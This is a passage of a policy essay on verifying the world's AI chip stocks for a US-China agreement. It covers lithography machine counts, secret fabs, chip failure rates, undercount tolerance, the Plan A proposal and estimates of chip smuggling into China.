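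The Chip Security Act, which was not yet law in early December, would add checks after export. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In July it was one of three chip bills set to join the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal wrote that this was the last approval needed and that the bill's text could appear within days. Another of the three chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

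The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips, such as location tracking or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so a buyer could hide evidence before the auditors came. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason. The audits would check chips already declared for export, so they would not show how many the factory had made.

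Industry resistance to the act may also be a poor guide to what is technically possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia staff had privately agreed that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

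### Trade secrets, distrust and surveillance

Chipmakers' strongest objection would probably be that inspections expose trade secrets. TSMC could lose business if one customer's volumes or yields leaked to a competitor. In 2021 the companies refused to name their customers, which suggests they take this risk seriously. Ilhan and colleagues propose that neutral third parties do the checking and that companies share data in forms that protect confidential details. For example, a neutral auditor could see the whole wafer log and give governments only the number of AI chips.

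Baker adds that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors at nuclear weapon bases, which were at least as sensitive as a fab. But those governments were protecting their own secrets and got equal access in return. TSMC would take a commercial risk for an agreement between other parties, so it might want technical safeguards and compensation for any leaks.

Governments may also doubt records kept by a rival's companies. But inspectors would not have to trust the records to learn from them, because false ones may conflict with other documents. Baker gives the example of Syria, which bought large amounts of barite, a dense mineral, between 2002 and 2006. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents said it was for acid filtration. Deliveries stopped at Syria's request after the destruction of a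 building that the IAEA concluded was very likely a secret reactor. A fab's declarations could similarly conflict with its wafer suppliers' invoices.

This reply is weaker if one government also controls the suppliers. Inspectors would then need evidence from their own instruments, such as sealed meters that sign their data cryptographically. The host might suspect inspectors of using these meters to spy. To address this, inspectors could bring several identical meters and let the host choose one to take apart and another to install.

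Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate AI together, would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections. In 2026, critics objected to this as surveillance and called it an "Orwellian dystopia". Alexander replied in July that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way, with registered factories, inspected pharmacies and a database of sales. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. Alexander thinks AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. Alexander guesses that Plan A's rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden to the 95th, but admits that the medicine rules cause a lot of paperwork and occasional severe shortages.

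The comparison works well for factories, because counting wafers at TSMC would not require monitoring what people do on their own computers. Alexander also argues that the January 2026 conditions already go a substantial part of the way to Plan A and caused little protest. But those conditions apply only to certain chips sold to China, so they are weak evidence that companies would accept inspections of all their production.

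Plan A also goes well beyond counting. It would eventually let either government shut down chips remotely, ban the training of new AI models that anyone can download, and perhaps tax consumer devices if their production grew enough. Someone could reasonably object to these measures and still accept inspectors at a fab, but the measures would be easier to introduce if a government knew where every AI chip was.

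## Counting lithography machines and finding undeclared production

Inspectors can check declarations only at plants they know about. To work out the most an unknown plant could make, they could count lithography machines as well as chips, since no fab can print advanced circuits without these machines. If inspectors find every machine in a declared fab, there are none left for a secret one. If some are missing, inspectors can calculate the maximum undeclared output from the number missing. The IAEA's count of Iran's centrifuges, while it lasted, served the same purpose.

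### How many wafers one machine can print

A leading-edge chip has dozens of layers, and the fab prints only the finest of them with EUV light. The wafer goes through an EUV machine once for each exposure, so

wafers per year = wafers per hour × hours per year × availability ÷ exposures per wafer.

Availability is the share of the time that the machine is running. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, rates the company's main EUV model, the NXE:3800E, at 220 wafers an hour. TSMC's 5 nm process has up to 14 EUV layers and its 3 nm process more than 20, according to van Gerven, in *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature*. With one exposure per layer and 90% availability, one machine could process

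220 × 8,760 × 0.9 ÷ 14 ≈ 124,000

5 nm wafers a year, or about 87,000 3 nm wafers at 20 exposures each.

Real machines make about a third of the 1.7 million passes a year calculated above. Kandek (2026), in notes on an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, reports that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 2 million EUV passes, or a year's work for 3.5 machines. That is about 570,000 passes per machine. At this pace, a machine can process about 41,000 5 nm wafers or 29,000 3 nm wafers a year.

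One reason for the gap is the dose, the amount of light energy that reaches the wafer. SemiAnalysis' *ASML Dilemma* explains that a fab that needs a higher dose has to run its machines more slowly, so each one processes fewer wafers. Many machines are also older models, and some are used for research or are not yet in full production.

To estimate the most a secret fab could produce, an inspector should use the machines' rated speed, because the fab might get more out of them than TSMC does. But even at the slower pace, one missing machine could support the production of 41,000 wafers, enough for about 870,000 packages like the B300 at 21.4 packages per wafer. The machine could do its share of the work for a 5,000-chip cluster in about two days, although the wafers would still need roughly three months to go through the rest of the fab.

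### ASML's deliveries and the machines in use

ASML reports its EUV sales every year, so outsiders can follow them fairly closely. The figures below for 2024 and 2025 come from ASML's *Financial performance*, and those for later years come from the capacity plans ASML (2026) announced in July.

| Year | EUV machines | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 44 | sales |
| 2025 | 48 | sales |
| 2026 | about 65 | production capacity |
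| 2027 | about 85 | planned capacity (30% more) |
| 2028 | about 110 | capacity under study (another 30%) |

The figures include two "high-NA" machines, a newer type that prints finer features, in 2024 and four in 2025, but leave this type out for later years. ASML may also sell fewer machines than it has the capacity to make. However, its plans are still growing. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that demand was outrunning them by October. CFi.CN's *ASML 26Q3业绩爆表 光刻机供不应求扩产再提速* (2026), a Chinese finance portal's summary of analysts' notes, says that ASML now expects to add more than 30% in 2028.

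The number of machines in use is also fairly easy to estimate. TSMC had 130 EUV machines in mid-2024, or 56% of the total, according to Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*. That implies about 230 worldwide. Adding half of ASML's 2024 EUV sales and all of its 2025 EUV sales gives about 300 at the end of 2025, which matches Kandek's figure for March 2026. If ASML sells 65 more in 2026 and no one retires any, the total will reach about 365 by the end of the year.

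Tom's Hardware also suggests that TSMC now has around 200 EUV machines. That looks too high for the end of 2025. ASML had sold only about 70 since mid-2024, and TSMC would have had to buy all of them to reach 200, while memory makers were buying too. If TSMC kept its 56% share, it had about 170. Epoch AI's wafer estimates for the last quarter of 2025 imply that TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm lines ran at about 64 million EUV passes a year. That is about 380,000 passes for each of the 170 machines, even fewer than Kandek's figures imply.

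A machine count could miss capacity added by upgrades. If ASML upgraded ten of the NXE:3800E's predecessors from 160 to 220 wafers an hour, the customer would gain as much capacity as from almost four more of the old machines. In 2025 ASML carried out so many upgrades that a substantial part of its EUV revenue moved from machine sales to services. A register would therefore need to record each machine's model and current speed, as well as its location.

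EUV machines are unusually easy to track. Each is the size of a bus, has more than 100,000 parts and needs three Boeing 747s to ship, according to McGuire's 2025 congressional testimony, *Protecting the Foundation*. ASML is the only maker, and its engineers keep visiting to service the machines. An owner who secretly moved one would have to take it apart, rebuild it in another cleanroom and maintain it without ASML's help. Because there are only a few hundred, inspectors could visit every machine instead of a sample.

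Inspectors would have to keep each machine on the list for a long time. About 95% of the lithography machines of all types that ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and there is an active second-hand market. A missing machine could therefore keep making chips for decades, long after a missing chip would be obsolete.

### How to print fine circuits without EUV

Counting EUV machines would not limit a fab that can do without them. The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

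smallest feature = *k*₁ × *λ* / NA,

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how much light the optics gather, and *k*₁ depends on the process. With *k*₁ at 0.3, an EUV machine with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an NA of 0.33 can print features of about 12 nm. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm and keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. These immersion machines can print features of about 43 nm.

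To get finer features, a fab can split one layer's pattern into several coarser patterns and print them one after another, with the lines of each falling between those of the last. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips made this way in 2022. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Fedasiuk and Torres write that a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each on an immersion machine. They estimate that Chinese fabs therefore use one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

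Each extra exposure also adds etching and another chance of misalignment, which lowers yields. According to the report, SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. If 20% of SMIC's large dies worked, compared with 70% of TSMC's, each working die would cost SMIC about five times as much. Few commercial fabs would accept that cost, but a government that wanted the chips badly enough might pay it.

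### China's stock of immersion machines

China has several hundred DUV immersion machines. According to McGuire, it bought 15 to 20 a year from ASML in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024, or 70% of ASML's immersion sales that year. Several think tanks repeat the 70% figure, but they seem to rely on the same investigation by a committee of the US House of Representatives.

China's purchases have since been uneven. Its share of the machines ASML sold fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML's revenue from mainland China more than doubled from the previous quarter, and its worldwide immersion sales rose by 17 machines, CFi.CN reported. Customers in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea were also ordering heavily, so many of those 17 may not have gone to China.

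We can gauge how many AI chips this stock could print by estimating how many machines Huawei would need to meet its reported 2026 target of 1.6 million logic dies. At 63 dies per wafer and a 20% yield, the target would take about 127,000 wafers. If immersion machines did all 80 steps for a 7 nm wafer, with 12 layers needing four exposures each and the other 68 needing one, each wafer would need 116 exposures, for a total of about 14.7 million. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that one machine can make at most 2.4 million exposures a year, so Huawei would need about six machines running without a break. At a third of that pace, which is roughly what EUV machines achieve, it would need about 18.

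Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the 90 machines bought in 2024 could alone support several million 7 nm wafers a year. That looks high, because with 116 exposures per wafer, they would process only 1.9 million wafers a year at top speed. They could process more if simpler machines print the less critical layers, as they usually do. Even at a third of top speed, the 90 machines could process almost five times as many wafers as Huawei's target requires.

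Lithography capacity therefore sets only a loose upper limit on China's AI chip output. Most of these machines print older types of chips, and other shortages, including HBM, keep output far below that limit. Even if a monitor counted every immersion machine in China, it would learn little about how many AI chips China makes, because the same machine can print 28 nm chips one week and 7 nm chips the next.

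### Servicing and proposed rules

Immersion machines also depend on their maker, ASML, for specialised maintenance about every six months. ASML still provides this service in China, according to CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), which attributes the six-month interval to one unnamed expert. CNAS argues that cutting off the service would significantly degrade China's machines within a year, while McGuire thinks China probably could not keep them running at all. Both favour tighter controls. Tom's Hardware mentions reports of grey-market upgrades to older machines, which suggests that Chinese companies can do some work on them without ASML.

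The Dutch government has blocked EUV exports to China since 2019. ASML also needs an export licence to sell immersion machines abroad, but most Chinese companies can still buy the less advanced models. American think tanks and lawmakers have proposed several ways to close this gap:

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| McGuire, November 2025 | Ban exports to China of all tools that can process 300 mm wafers, and apply American rules to allies' exports until the allies match them |
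| CNAS, December 2025 | Ban sales of all immersion machines to China and stop allied companies from servicing those already there |
| Fedasiuk and Torres, April 2026 | Control machines by measured performance instead of declared use, presume denial for the whole country, and restrict servicing |
| MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress | Ban the sale and servicing of critical tools for China, including immersion machines, after a set period for diplomacy |

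These proposals are meant to keep China from making chips, which can conflict with counting them. ASML's service visits are probably the best outside source on where China's immersion machines are and how heavily they are used. If the visits stopped, fewer machines might run, but outsiders would lose track of those that did. An agreement could instead let ASML keep servicing the machines if it reported each one's location and number of exposures. China might accept this more readily than a ban, but it would still have to let a foreign supplier report on its fabs.

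Controls based on a machine's measured performance would suit a monitor better than controls based on its declared use. A buyer can say that a machine is for 28 nm chips, but inspectors can test how precisely it aligns one exposure with the next, which multiple exposures depend on.

### China's own lithography machines

A count based on ASML's sales would become less useful if China built its own machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China apparently had a prototype EUV machine. CNAS notes that the prototype would not be commercially viable before 2030, and that Beijing has overstated such breakthroughs before. ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion of research to bring EUV to market, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*. China might be quicker, because it knows the method works and can hire people who have used it. But ASML also relies on about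 5,100 suppliers, and China would have to replace many of them.

China is closer to having its own immersion machine. SMIC has been testing one from Yuliangsheng, a Chinese start-up. CNAS cautions that such tools take years to become commercially viable and are hard for fabs to add to their production lines.

In October 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, dismissed Chinese lithography makers as a competitive threat and said their progress was not significant, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). Fouquet has an interest in reassuring investors, but ASML has better information about its rivals than most outsiders do.

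McGuire estimated in late 2025 that a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no more advanced than 90 nm, a process that first came to market in 2004. At the density of processors from that time, the H100's 80 billion transistors would cover most of a wafer. If Yuliangsheng's lithography machine works well in production, lithography will soon no longer limit such a fab to 90 nm, but the fab would also need Chinese versions of the other advanced tools.

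### What a secret fab would need

A new leading-edge fab costs $10 billion to $20 billion, and equipment makes up 70–80% of that, according to IAPS. A secret fab could be much smaller. To make 100,000 packages like the B300 in a year, it would need about 4,700 wafers at TSMC's yields, which is about a tenth of what one EUV machine can process. But its cost would not fall in proportion, because even a tiny line needs one of each of the dozens of types of machine used to process a wafer.

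McGuire reports that five firms (Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan) hold 80–85% of the world market for those machines. They and competitors in allied countries make all of the most advanced tools. To equip an undeclared fab, a buyer would have to hide orders placed with several suppliers or remove machines from declared fabs unnoticed.

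The building would also be hard to disguise. A large fab typically employs thousands of people, draws on the order of 100 megawatts and uses millions of litres of purified water a day. It also needs a steady supply of nitrogen, often from a gas plant next door, and toxic gases that few other industries buy. A small line would need much less of everything, but it would still need a cleanroom, air handling, waste treatment and engineers with rare skills, and each EUV machine it used would draw more than a megawatt.

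A fab is also harder to keep secret because it takes years to build, and engineers then need time to raise its yield. Throughout this period, satellites could photograph the site and any worker could reveal it.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates monitoring for new fabs as high in technological readiness, meaning that no technical hurdles remain, and rates equipment controls and fab inspections as medium. The paper describes these ratings as preliminary estimates, and no one has tested them against a fab that someone was trying to hide. They matter most for the paper's proposed moratorium on new AI chips, under which rival states would only have to verify that cutting-edge production had stopped.

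A government that wanted undeclared chips could make them in a known fab and lie about its output, instead of building a secret one. McGuire lists new SMIC fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that officially work at 28 nm, and believes they are pushing well below that. Almost 60% of the fabs for older types of chips that opened worldwide between 2023 and 2025 are in China, so there are many places to hide an advanced line. A fab looks the same from above whatever chips it makes, so inspectors would have to go inside and look for extra masks, or for more etching and deposition machines than 28 nm chips require.

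### Are secret fabs easier to find than secret data centres?

Koopmanschap and Barten argued in July 2026 that secret fabs are not yet a pressing problem, because a fab for leading AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret. They expect secret fabs to become feasible as AI methods improve, because a project will need less computing power to violate an agreement and a smaller, simpler fab will be enough. Even then, they argue, the fab will be larger and easier to detect than a data centre with enough chips for the same violation, so the search for hidden data centres would fail before the controls on fabs did.

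Small data centres are hard to find in satellite images. In one test, detection software found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample was small, but the physical size of the equipment also suggests that smaller sites are harder to spot. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of about 2,000 m². A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

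They offer only argument about fabs, with no estimate of how small a secret fab could be, how much power it would draw or how many people it would employ. They list fabs, along with smelters and paper mills, among the industrial sites whose steady demand for electricity resembles a data centre's. Electricity records might therefore point to a large fab without identifying it as one.

Even so, a fab would probably be easier to find. At TSMC's yields, 1,000 H100-equivalents would take only about 400 Blackwell-class packages, or 19 logic wafers, which fit in a single wafer pod. The chips would fit in a few racks, but making them would still take a nearly complete fab.

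Fabs may not become much simpler as less computing power is needed. Each wafer goes through the same steps however many wafers a fab makes, so a fab that makes fewer chips can be smaller but is hardly less complex. It would be much simpler only if older types of chips were good enough. That could happen, but someone would then need many more chips and much more electricity, and the larger data centre would be easier to find.

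### A state with its own suppliers

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a few companies' control of the supply chain, which they expect to last for years. They leave open how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement at home. Their argument is strong when applied to a company or a small country, which would have to buy its machines from suppliers who could report the sale.

It is weaker for China, which already has hundreds of immersion machines, makes many other tools and could order its companies to keep quiet. The government also controls the customs data, electricity records and airspace that foreign inspectors would want to use. IAPS notes that American officials already need the Chinese government's permission to inspect how companies use imported equipment.

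To make 100,000 undeclared packages a year, each with two large 7 nm dies, China would need about 16,400 wafers and 1.9 million exposures at a 20% yield. Three immersion machines could make those exposures at a third of their top speed. If the packages performed like Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has about a fifth of a B300's computing power, they would add up to roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten think a data centre of that size might escape detection if it were deliberately hidden, so both the fab and the chips could remain secret. China would also need about 800,000 HBM stacks, which might be harder to obtain than the three machines.

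Inspectors could use ASML's sales records as the initial inventory, since the company accounts for about 90% of immersion machine shipments, according to the American Enterprise Institute. China would have to show inspectors each machine on the list or prove that it had scrapped or resold the machine. Inspectors could find three missing machines among several hundred, or about 1%, by checking serial numbers. They would have no comparable foreign sales list for machines made by Chinese companies.

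## From yearly output to the number of chips in existence

A government worried about a rival's AI projects needs to know how many working chips the rival has, however old they are. Inspectors could get from yearly output to that number with a simple sum:

chips in existence = opening stock + chips made since − chips that have failed or that owners have destroyed.

Inspectors with access to the plants would know almost exactly how many new chips were made. They would know much less about how many chips already existed when monitoring began, or how many fail, since failures happen in data centres all over the world.

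### How long AI chips last

There is little public evidence on how long AI chips last, partly because most of them are less than two years old. Large cloud companies usually spread the cost of a server over five or six years, but that is an accounting assumption, and the hardware may last longer. Owners also currently have good reason to keep old chips. CNAS reported in May 2026 that renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier, because growth in demand had outweighed the gains from more efficient chips.

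Some chips fail much sooner. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips and HBM interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. If each interruption had meant the permanent loss of a chip, the failure rate would have been about 9% a year. The true rate was probably much lower, since many chips work again after a restart or repair.

While the stock is growing quickly, old age hardly affects the total. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and every chip retired after five years, only about 1% of all the computing power ever made would have retired. Early failures matter more. Losing 9% of chips a year would make the stock about 9% smaller, and losing 2% a year would make it about 2% smaller. On a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, that is a difference of about 1.4 million. If a treaty held output constant, old age would matter too, because owners of chips with a five-year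 life would retire a fifth of the stock every year.

Inspectors therefore could not just accept an owner's figure for dead chips. An owner of 100,000 chips who lost 2% a year but reported 5% could hide 3,000 working chips in the first year without altering any factory records. Inspectors would have to treat each dead chip like a factory reject and watch someone crush it, which would stop the owner from presenting the same chip twice. But they usually could not read the identifier in a dead chip's fuses, so an owner could put a working chip's label on a dummy. To catch this, inspectors would need to open some of the packages.

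### The chips that already exist

The largest gap is the opening stock, meaning the chips made before counting starts, because no one entered them in a common register when they left the factory. In Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents have no named owner, and 3.36 million of those are outside the Chinese total.

Most of the 3.36 million are probably not hidden. Epoch AI says that the most important owners in this group are likely "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data centres. At roughly 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, that could power 850,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the group. Other owners include businesses that run their own AI models, American national laboratories and "sovereign AI" projects, which governments support but companies mostly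 own. Inspectors could trace many of these chips by asking sellers for their customer lists.

The group is also calculated as a remainder, so errors in the other groups' counts affect it. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice because it had not subtracted them from "Other". The correction removed about a million H100-equivalents, almost as many as the Chinese total. Smuggled chips are probably in this group too, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to the first buyer, even if that buyer later sends the chips to China.

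The 20.2 million figure excludes unsold chips, which Epoch AI's ownership data leave out. Nvidia reportedly held 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, and by early March 2026 it had made about 250,000 more in response to Chinese orders, according to IFP. Yet Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November. Nvidia may have sold many of the rest elsewhere, but inspectors would have to check its warehouses as well as its customers' data centres.

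They would also have to count stored dies and HBM, because a country that declared only finished chips could package these parts after the count began. Huawei relied on a stockpile of TSMC dies in 2024 and 2025, according to Patel and colleagues.

As the total stock of chips grows, the chips that inspectors missed at the start make up a smaller share of it. Suppose inspectors overlook 5% of an initial stock of 20 million H100-equivalents but record every chip made afterwards. The table compares growth of 2.5-fold a year with the 3.3-fold a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2022, assuming no chips fail.

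| Years after counting starts | Total at 2.5-fold growth | Share missed | Total at 3.3-fold growth | Share missed | Amount missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 5% | 20 million | 5% | 1 million |
| 1 | 50 million | 2% | 66 million | 1.5% | 1 million |
| 2 | 125 million | 0.8% | 218 million | 0.5% | 1 million |
| 3 | 313 million | 0.3% | 719 million | 0.1% | 1 million |

The last column does not change. If each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a million of them could finish a training run of 10^25 operations, the size Shavit wanted to detect, in about seven hours. A hidden million H100-equivalents may not give their owner much of an advantage if other developers are free to use hundreds of millions, but they could be decisive if everyone else has stopped.

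### How much error an agreement can tolerate

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that American and Chinese intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other country's stock of chips to within 5%, and that this would be enough for a minimal agreement. He does not expect either side to make a serious effort to hide chips until quite late, so ordinary business records should exist for most of them. Governments could also prove how many chips they have during negotiations.

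A critic replied that public estimates vary too much to justify this confidence, citing the 50% gap between SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's figures for Huawei's output in 2025. The critic doubted that intelligence agencies would do better than independent researchers in the next few years, and thought China might reasonably distrust production records from American manufacturers. A small error would also matter more if the agreement required countries to destroy most of their chips.

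If inspectors miss a share *u* of the chips and a country destroys a share *c* of the ones they counted, the share of the original stock that survives is

(1 − *c*) + *c* × *u*.

If 5% of a country's chips are uncounted, destroying 90% of the counted chips leaves 10% + 0.9 × 5% = 14.5% of the original stock, which is 45% more chips than the agreement intended.

| Share of counted chips destroyed | Intended remainder | Remainder if 1.5% went uncounted | Remainder if 5% went uncounted |
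|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50.8% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 11.4% | 14.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 2.5% | 6.0% |

A 5% error is therefore tolerable for an agreement that halves the stock, but it would undermine one that eliminates nearly all of it. A 5% undercount of American chips would also worry China much more than a 5% undercount of Chinese chips would worry the United States. Five percent of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents with named owners, mostly large American companies, is 785,000, which is 70% of the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China.

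Greenblatt's 5% looks realistic for chips sold by American companies, since Epoch AI used public information to come within 2% of Nvidia's own total. It looks optimistic for China, where outsiders disagree about both domestic production and smuggling. Agencies have sources that researchers lack, but no public record shows how well they count chips.

### Plan A's estimate of what would stay hidden

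Greenblatt also co-wrote the AI Futures Project's Plan A with five others. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out the plan as a fictional history of the years to 2040. Its authors recommend the plan but do not expect events to unfold this way, although they do regard the effects that follow from the plan as predictions. In the story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and start by finding the chips that already exist.

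In *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the search begins with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within a year it covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Sellers and chip plants publish their large sales, buyers publish their purchases, and each country inspects the other's sites. About 1% of the computing power sold cannot be traced to a final location, mainly because smugglers kept no customer records and owners had already scrapped some chips. Satellite images later reveal half of this, and the governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who declares the rest.

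Many accounts of the plan say that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. That figure comes from Scott Alexander's summary, *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), which credits it to the plan's supplement on covert projects. Hamamoto notes that in the main text, each side is instead confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Both figures could be right, because some of the chips inspectors fail to find would be broken or scrapped.

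Either figure would require much better information than the public has today. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, say that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare. But outside researchers have matched only 15% of the world's total to specific buildings. Governments could demand records that researchers cannot get, so the gap would narrow quickly if both sides cooperated. The last few percent would be harder to trace, especially if a government helped to conceal them.

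In the version of the scenario with a secret project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. That is 0.25% of the total, or 0.5% of the half used for AI research and development. The authors argue that such a project would fall far behind, because computing power drives much of AI progress. Alexander reports their estimate that a country hiding 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

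The secret project might be larger than the scenario assumes. If inspectors missed 1.5% of 200 million H100-equivalents, 3 million would be unaccounted for, six times as many as the project is assumed to have. A government might not be able to gather all of them, but it could also collect chips from companies too small to have to declare theirs. About 180 front companies with 2,800 H100-equivalents each could supply the project in the scenario.

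A secret project that could not buy replacements would gradually lose chips to failures. After ten years, it would have 82% of its chips left at a failure rate of 2% a year, but only 39% at 9%. A bigger weakness in the argument is that Plan A would make nearly all AI research public, so a secret project could copy any improved methods. Plan A accepts this risk, and partly for that reason it would have the open projects advance mainly by using more chips, which a secret project could not copy.

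### Smuggling after the factory gate

A chip's first owner can resell it, smuggle it abroad or rent it to someone else. American export controls have made smuggling into China profitable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the scale of this smuggling in two ways, one starting with chips that reportedly left legal channels and the other with sellers in China.

| | Diversion method | Resale method |
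|---|---|---|
| Evidence | indictments and news reports of diverted or missing chips | news reports on the Chinese grey market |
| Calculation | reported chips, reduced for false or overstated claims, divided by the share of smuggling that comes to light | number of sellers times chips per seller, divided by the share of smuggled chips that pass through sellers |
| Main assumptions | about 25% comes to light (range 10–80%) | 38–150 sellers in 2024 and 20–200 in 2025; about 82% of chips pass through them |
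| Median, in H100-equivalents | 530,000 | 700,000 |
| 90% range | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 230,000 to 2.3 million |

Epoch AI's combined estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. It is larger than the secret project in Plan A's scenario, although China could declare these chips under an agreement.

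The detection rate has the largest effect on the first method's estimate. If reporters and prosecutors had correctly identified 150,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, a detection rate of 80% would imply about 190,000 in total, while a rate of 10% would imply 1.5 million. Epoch AI based its central figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling.

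The two methods agree fairly well but are not fully independent, because both use investigative journalism and several cases appear in both sets of evidence. Epoch AI also combined the results by averaging random draws, which makes the range too narrow if the methods share errors. An earlier estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the ChinaTalk newsletter adds limited support because it built on the CNAS study that inspired Epoch AI's resale method.

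Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of reported diversions. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Grunewald writes that a Bangkok firm reportedly received servers worth about that much, which would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total, so checking the electricity supply would have cast doubt on the declared destination.

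The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, but it did not publish a new count. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If Nvidia is right, Epoch AI's list shrinks by 111,000 H100-equivalents, or almost 40%.

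Newer evidence mostly points to more smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports, based on SemiAnalysis's data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips. That figure is near the top of Epoch AI's range, but it may include chips smuggled in 2026.

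Customs records provide a check that does not depend on catching smugglers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries often record the same trade differently, so smuggling may not explain the whole gap. Searches for individual shipments have found far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth $13.4 million, and says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

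A production total would let inspectors calculate the maximum number of chips that could have been smuggled, without guessing how much smuggling goes undetected. If factories had made 20.2 million H100-equivalents and inspectors had verified 19.2 million at their declared sites, smugglers could have taken at most a million. In today's public data, 3.36 million H100-equivalents have no named owner. That is five times Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, so the maximum is still too high to be much help. It would fall as inspectors verified more owners. With serial numbers, inspectors could also identify the missing chips and their last declared buyer, as Nvidia tried to do at Megaspeed.

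China's declaration would provide another check. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so owners could declare them without admitting to a crime there. If China declared 1.8 million H100-equivalents but legal imports and domestic production accounted for only 1.1 million, the other 700,000 would be a direct measure of smuggling.

### Chips that stay put but change users

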